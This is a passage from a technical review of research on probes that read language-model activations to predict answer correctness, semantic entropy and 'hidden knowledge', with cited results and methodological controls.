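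Probes also work to some extent on newer models. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained them to predict whether Qwen3 models would solve mathematics problems and reports Brier scores from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. These scores are hard to judge without knowing the models' accuracy. If a model is right 85% of the time, always predicting 85% gives a score of about 0.13 without using the activations.

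### Ruling out difficulty and visible clues

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model. Questions about obscure people are hard for every model, so a probe that detected only how obscure the person was would still predict many errors.

One control is to test a classifier that receives only the question's text. In *HARISSA* (2026), such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Evidently, the wording reveals much about a question's difficulty on BBH but almost nothing on MedQA. A probe that scored 0.74 would therefore be informative on MedQA, but on BBH it would only match the text classifier.

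Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a stricter control. They trained one probe to predict a model's success from its own activations on the question, and another to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations. If the model's own activations contain information that the other model's lack, such as whether this model has retrieved the fact, the first probe should do better. On full datasets, it had no reliable advantage.

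They point out that models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, with about 80% agreement on factual ones. Anything in model B's activations that predicts B's success will therefore usually predict A's as well. To remove this overlap, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations then predicted its success better than the other model's activations did, but this was not true in mathematics. On TriviaQA, the AUROC advantage, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034 for four models, the largest being Qwen3 32B.

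This is good evidence that activations carry some model-specific information about factual recall, but the test exaggerates how useful that information is. On these questions B is right exactly when A is wrong, so any sign of B's own success pushes the probe for A toward the wrong prediction. On an ordinary mix of questions, the advantage was close to zero. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the names and nouns in a question, without its syntax, accounted for much of the predictive power on factual tasks, which suggests that much of the signal is familiarity with the subject.

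Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in models that reuse the same layers several times. When answers to different questions were compared, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They still helped to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

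The text of an answer can also reveal an error. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on the activations. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without a probe.

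As a related control, *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capability a query requires, then tested them on queries whose wording suggested the wrong one. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used only the text. The same design would be useful for testing probes that predict correctness, for instance with easy questions about obscure-sounding names.

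### Reading semantic entropy from one answer

A probe doesn't have to predict correctness. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict how much a model's answers would differ in meaning if someone sampled ten of them. Training takes four steps:

1. Generate one answer to each question by greedy decoding and store the activations.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
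3. Label each question "high" or "low" by comparing its entropy with a cut-off γ.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from the stored activations.

The cut-off makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. It is the γ that minimises

Σ (H − mean of the low group)² + Σ (H − mean of the high group)²,

where H is a question's semantic entropy and each sum covers one group. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.8 and 2.1, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.8. No step uses a reference answer, so researchers can train the probe on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

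The probes predicted the high and low labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. A system could therefore decline a question without first writing an answer.

A probe might only be recognising question types. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues believe this explains why probes on even the early layers of Llama 2 7B scored very high on that dataset.

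As a check, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had not been trained on prompts with passages, but its predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, fell too. The questions were the same in both conditions, so their topics can't explain the drop, but adding any passage might change the activations in a way that lowers the score, whether or not it contains the answer. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would test this.

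The practical purpose of these probes is to detect wrong answers. On datasets like those in training, semantic entropy probes did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness, with average differences between −2.0 and +2.8 AUROC points. On unseen datasets, semantic entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

One reason may be that a correctness probe can learn which topics a model is weak on, which does not help on other topics. Another may be that semantic entropy is a property of the model's output distribution, while correctness also depends on the world and on a grader. The trade-off is that semantic entropy misses misconceptions that the model repeats every time, so a probe trained to predict it will probably miss them too.

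Measuring semantic entropy directly takes five to ten times the computation of generating a single answer. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation, but it is less accurate than repeated sampling. A service could run the probe on every question and sample repeatedly only for the ones it flags, although this would miss any high-entropy question the probe failed to flag.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that activations capture uncertainty over meanings. It is less clear whether models represent this separately from uncertainty over wording. Many of the tests used answers of about 15 characters, for which semantic and word-level entropy are nearly the same, so a probe trained on one would also predict the other.

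The tests with full sentences of about 100 characters are more informative, though their evidence is suggestive but indirect. Probes still predicted semantic entropy in Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and they worked best in the middle layers more often than with short answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly choose the next token, which in a full sentence is often a matter of phrasing.

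A direct test would compare questions with the same semantic entropy but different numbers of likely wordings. For example, the model might always answer Paris to two questions, with one likely phrasing for the first and eight for the second. If the probe's score stayed the same while word-level entropy rose, the model would be representing uncertainty about meaning separately from uncertainty about wording. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect this, because a calibrated model has to predict the spread of meanings before it writes the first token.

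### Right answers that a model ranks first but does not produce

Uncertainty, however well a probe reads it, doesn't reveal which answer is right. For that, Gekhman and colleagues compute K, their measure of knowledge as the share of right-and-wrong pairs ranked correctly, from *external* scores, which use only token probabilities, and from *internal* ones, which can use activations. They say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

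K(internal score) > max K(external score) + Δ,

where K is an average over the facts, the maximum runs over all external scores, and Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for someone's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, because these answers are hard to guess and usually unique. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, generated one more with greedy decoding, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. They scored the answers internally with a probe, and externally with the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability and P(True).

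If the right answers in a probe's training data come from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, the probe can learn to tell the two kinds of question apart without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature.

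The probe gave the highest K for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were as follows:

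| Candidate | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

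The probe ranks every pair correctly, so Gemma has perfect knowledge of this fact by the definition. Yet the probe gives even the best answer a probability below one half, which is possible because a perfect ranking doesn't require a high probability for any answer. Both right answers also contain a word from the question, which makes this example easier than it looks.

The probe scores a supplied answer, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Comparing the probe with the probability of generating an answer therefore mixes the difference between internal and external signals with the difference between recognition and production. P(True) is a fairer comparison because it also scores a supplied answer. It was the best external score in every setting, and it is why Llama's gap is so small. Much of the knowledge that looks hidden in Llama can be obtained by asking it to check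 an answer. Even this comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while P(True) had no such training.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Surprisingly, in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the answer's probability must also be below 1%.

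The probe is unlikely to have ranked the right answers first by luck. The figures that Gekhman and colleagues give for checking their grader imply an average of more than 200 distinct answers per question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. The probe also can't simply be favouring probable answers, because these answers were extremely improbable.

Format is harder to rule out. The right answers in the probe's training data all matched the reference exactly, so the probe may have learned to score names higher when they are formatted as in the database. The added reference answers also have that format, while many sampled answers don't. As with rewordings, it would help to add a decoy, here a *wrong* name from the same database that the model had also never generated. If the probe ranked the decoy first nearly as often as the reference answer, the 9% would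 mostly reflect format.

These cases also limit the practical benefit. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the list raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the right answer. Orgad and colleagues found gains of 30 to 40 percentage points from a similar method on some groups of questions, including ones where the model usually gave a wrong answer. Greedy decoding does badly on such groups almost by definition, so those gains don't apply to questions in general.

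### From an internal signal to words

Orgad and colleagues cite Yona and others (2024), who found that the models of the time expressed their uncertainty poorly in text. Asking for a number doesn't necessarily help. When Gekhman and colleagues prompted models to rate an answer's correctness on scales such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 100, the ratings worked much worse than P(True), which uses the probability the model assigns to a verdict instead of the verdict itself.

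Choosing a word discards the model's degree of confidence in it. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both print "yes". Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3 0.6B a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered "yes" for all 1,200 conclusions, though only half were valid. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no", which they call the margin, still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

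The margin was positive every time, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered "yes". The fix is to answer "yes" only when the margin exceeds a threshold τ. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 argument structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it moved the average margin close to zero.

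| Model | Accuracy when limited to "yes" or "no" | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe adds little to the margin, and less in the larger models. Some of its success came from the proposed conclusion alone, since a probe on the smallest model still reached 0.817 without the premises. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped the roles, the score without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. The activations therefore do contain information about whether the conclusion follows, but a study without this control would have overstated how much.

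Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their results support this for logic problems but don't establish it for facts. Shifting a threshold changes every score by the same amount and leaves the candidates in the same order, so it can't explain why Gekhman and colleagues' probe *ranked* answers better than P(True) did. The threshold problem also disappeared once models reached 4 billion parameters, which makes it a doubtful explanation for overconfident answers from large chatbots.

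Other researchers try to change what the model writes. Kossen and colleagues cite several methods that fine-tune a model so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, including one by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2023), *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. Improving the internal signal may not be enough to change the text. In *HARISSA*, fine-tuning a model to predict its own correctness made the probe more accurate but barely changed the answers. The system uses its probes to decide which size of model should handle a query. A chatbot could similarly use a probe's score to add a warning, without the model having to express doubt.

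A probe can warn that an answer may be wrong even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. But whether the model uses it matters a great deal for the claim that a model "knows" an answer is wrong and states it anyway. On the 82 conclusions that Qwen3 4B misjudged, a probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time, but that alone can't show that the signal affects how the model answers.

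Testing this requires changing the signal and watching the output. Che and Li changed features that track familiar names and found that they had little effect at normal strength. Ashuach and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for their correctness signal, and Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. If shifting the correctness signal within its normal range made a model more likely to add "I'm not sure", the signal would help control whether the model expresses uncertainty. If nothing changed, the probe would be detecting information that the network computes but doesn't use to express uncertainty.
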